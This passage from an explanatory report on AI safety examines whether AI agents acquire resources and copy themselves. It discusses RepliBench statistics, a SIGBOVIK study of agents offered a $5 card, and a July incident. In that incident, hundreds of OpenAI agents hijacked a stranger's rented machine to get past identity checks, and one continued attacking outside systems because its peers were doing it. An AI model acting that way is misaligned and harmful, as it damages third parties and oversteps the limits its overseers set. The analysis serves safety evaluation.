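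The RepliBench figures count a task as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time passes such a test 52 per cent of the time. A model that can do each step separately may also fail at the whole task. If an agent needs four steps to copy itself and has a 60 per cent chance of completing each, it completes all four only 13 per cent of the time. Even at that rate, an operator that runs thousands of attempts could expect hundreds of successes.

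In these tests the agent is told to obtain the resource, so they can't show whether it would do so unasked. Many also use simplified stand-ins for real companies, which may be easier or harder to deal with than the originals. The July incident is better evidence on one point, because agents took over a real machine that a stranger had already rented and worked from it for about four days. This let them avoid the identity checks that had stopped earlier models. But hundreds of agents shared the work, many had very large budgets, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what a single agent used by a customer could do.

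### Whether agents take what they can get

The only direct test of how agents respond to free money is a small, half-joking study written for SIGBOVIK, a conference for humorous computer science. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a prepaid card with $5 on it. They told the agents that the card was a thank-you gift to use however they wanted on the internet, and asked them to please spend it.

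Seven agents refused. Some answered that an AI has no use for purchases, one advised the researchers to freeze the card, and another decided the card was stolen. An eighth agent began to consider the offer and never finished. The other three chose to give the money to charity, although nobody had mentioned charity. One picked the Wikimedia Foundation but left the payment to the researchers. Another, which had access to stored information about a security researcher's work, picked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The same agent without that information picked Doctors Without Borders.

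None of the eleven agents bought anything for itself, which is mildly reassuring. But even if the trials had been independent, zero self-serving purchases in eleven would be compatible with a true rate as high as 24 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The trials weren't fully independent, since eight of the eleven agents ran models from OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the agents that refused could also read the draft paper and guessed that it was part of a study.

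The offer tested something different from acquisition. Developers train agents to be wary of card numbers, so a refusal may show caution about fraud rather than a lack of interest in money. The agents also had no task that $5 would have helped with, and the request to spend the money discouraged them from saving it. A more direct test would give an agent a balance that it could spend, return or keep for later tasks, and would vary how much the money helped with its current task.

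Comparing the study with the July incident suggests that an agent's situation greatly affects how it behaves. Most of the agents in the study turned down money its owner had offered them, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents used credentials that nobody had offered. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models differed. OpenAI's agents also had a hard task, long budgets and other agents already doing the same thing. One of them acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

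Instructions matter too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on these cybersecurity tasks. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the rate to less than 1 per cent of the rate under a plain research setup. That is a large effect for a change that needs no retraining, but the number of incidents still depends on the starting rate. If models had compromised outside infrastructure in 20 per cent of attempts before, a rate a hundred times lower would still produce 128 cases in a run of 64,000.
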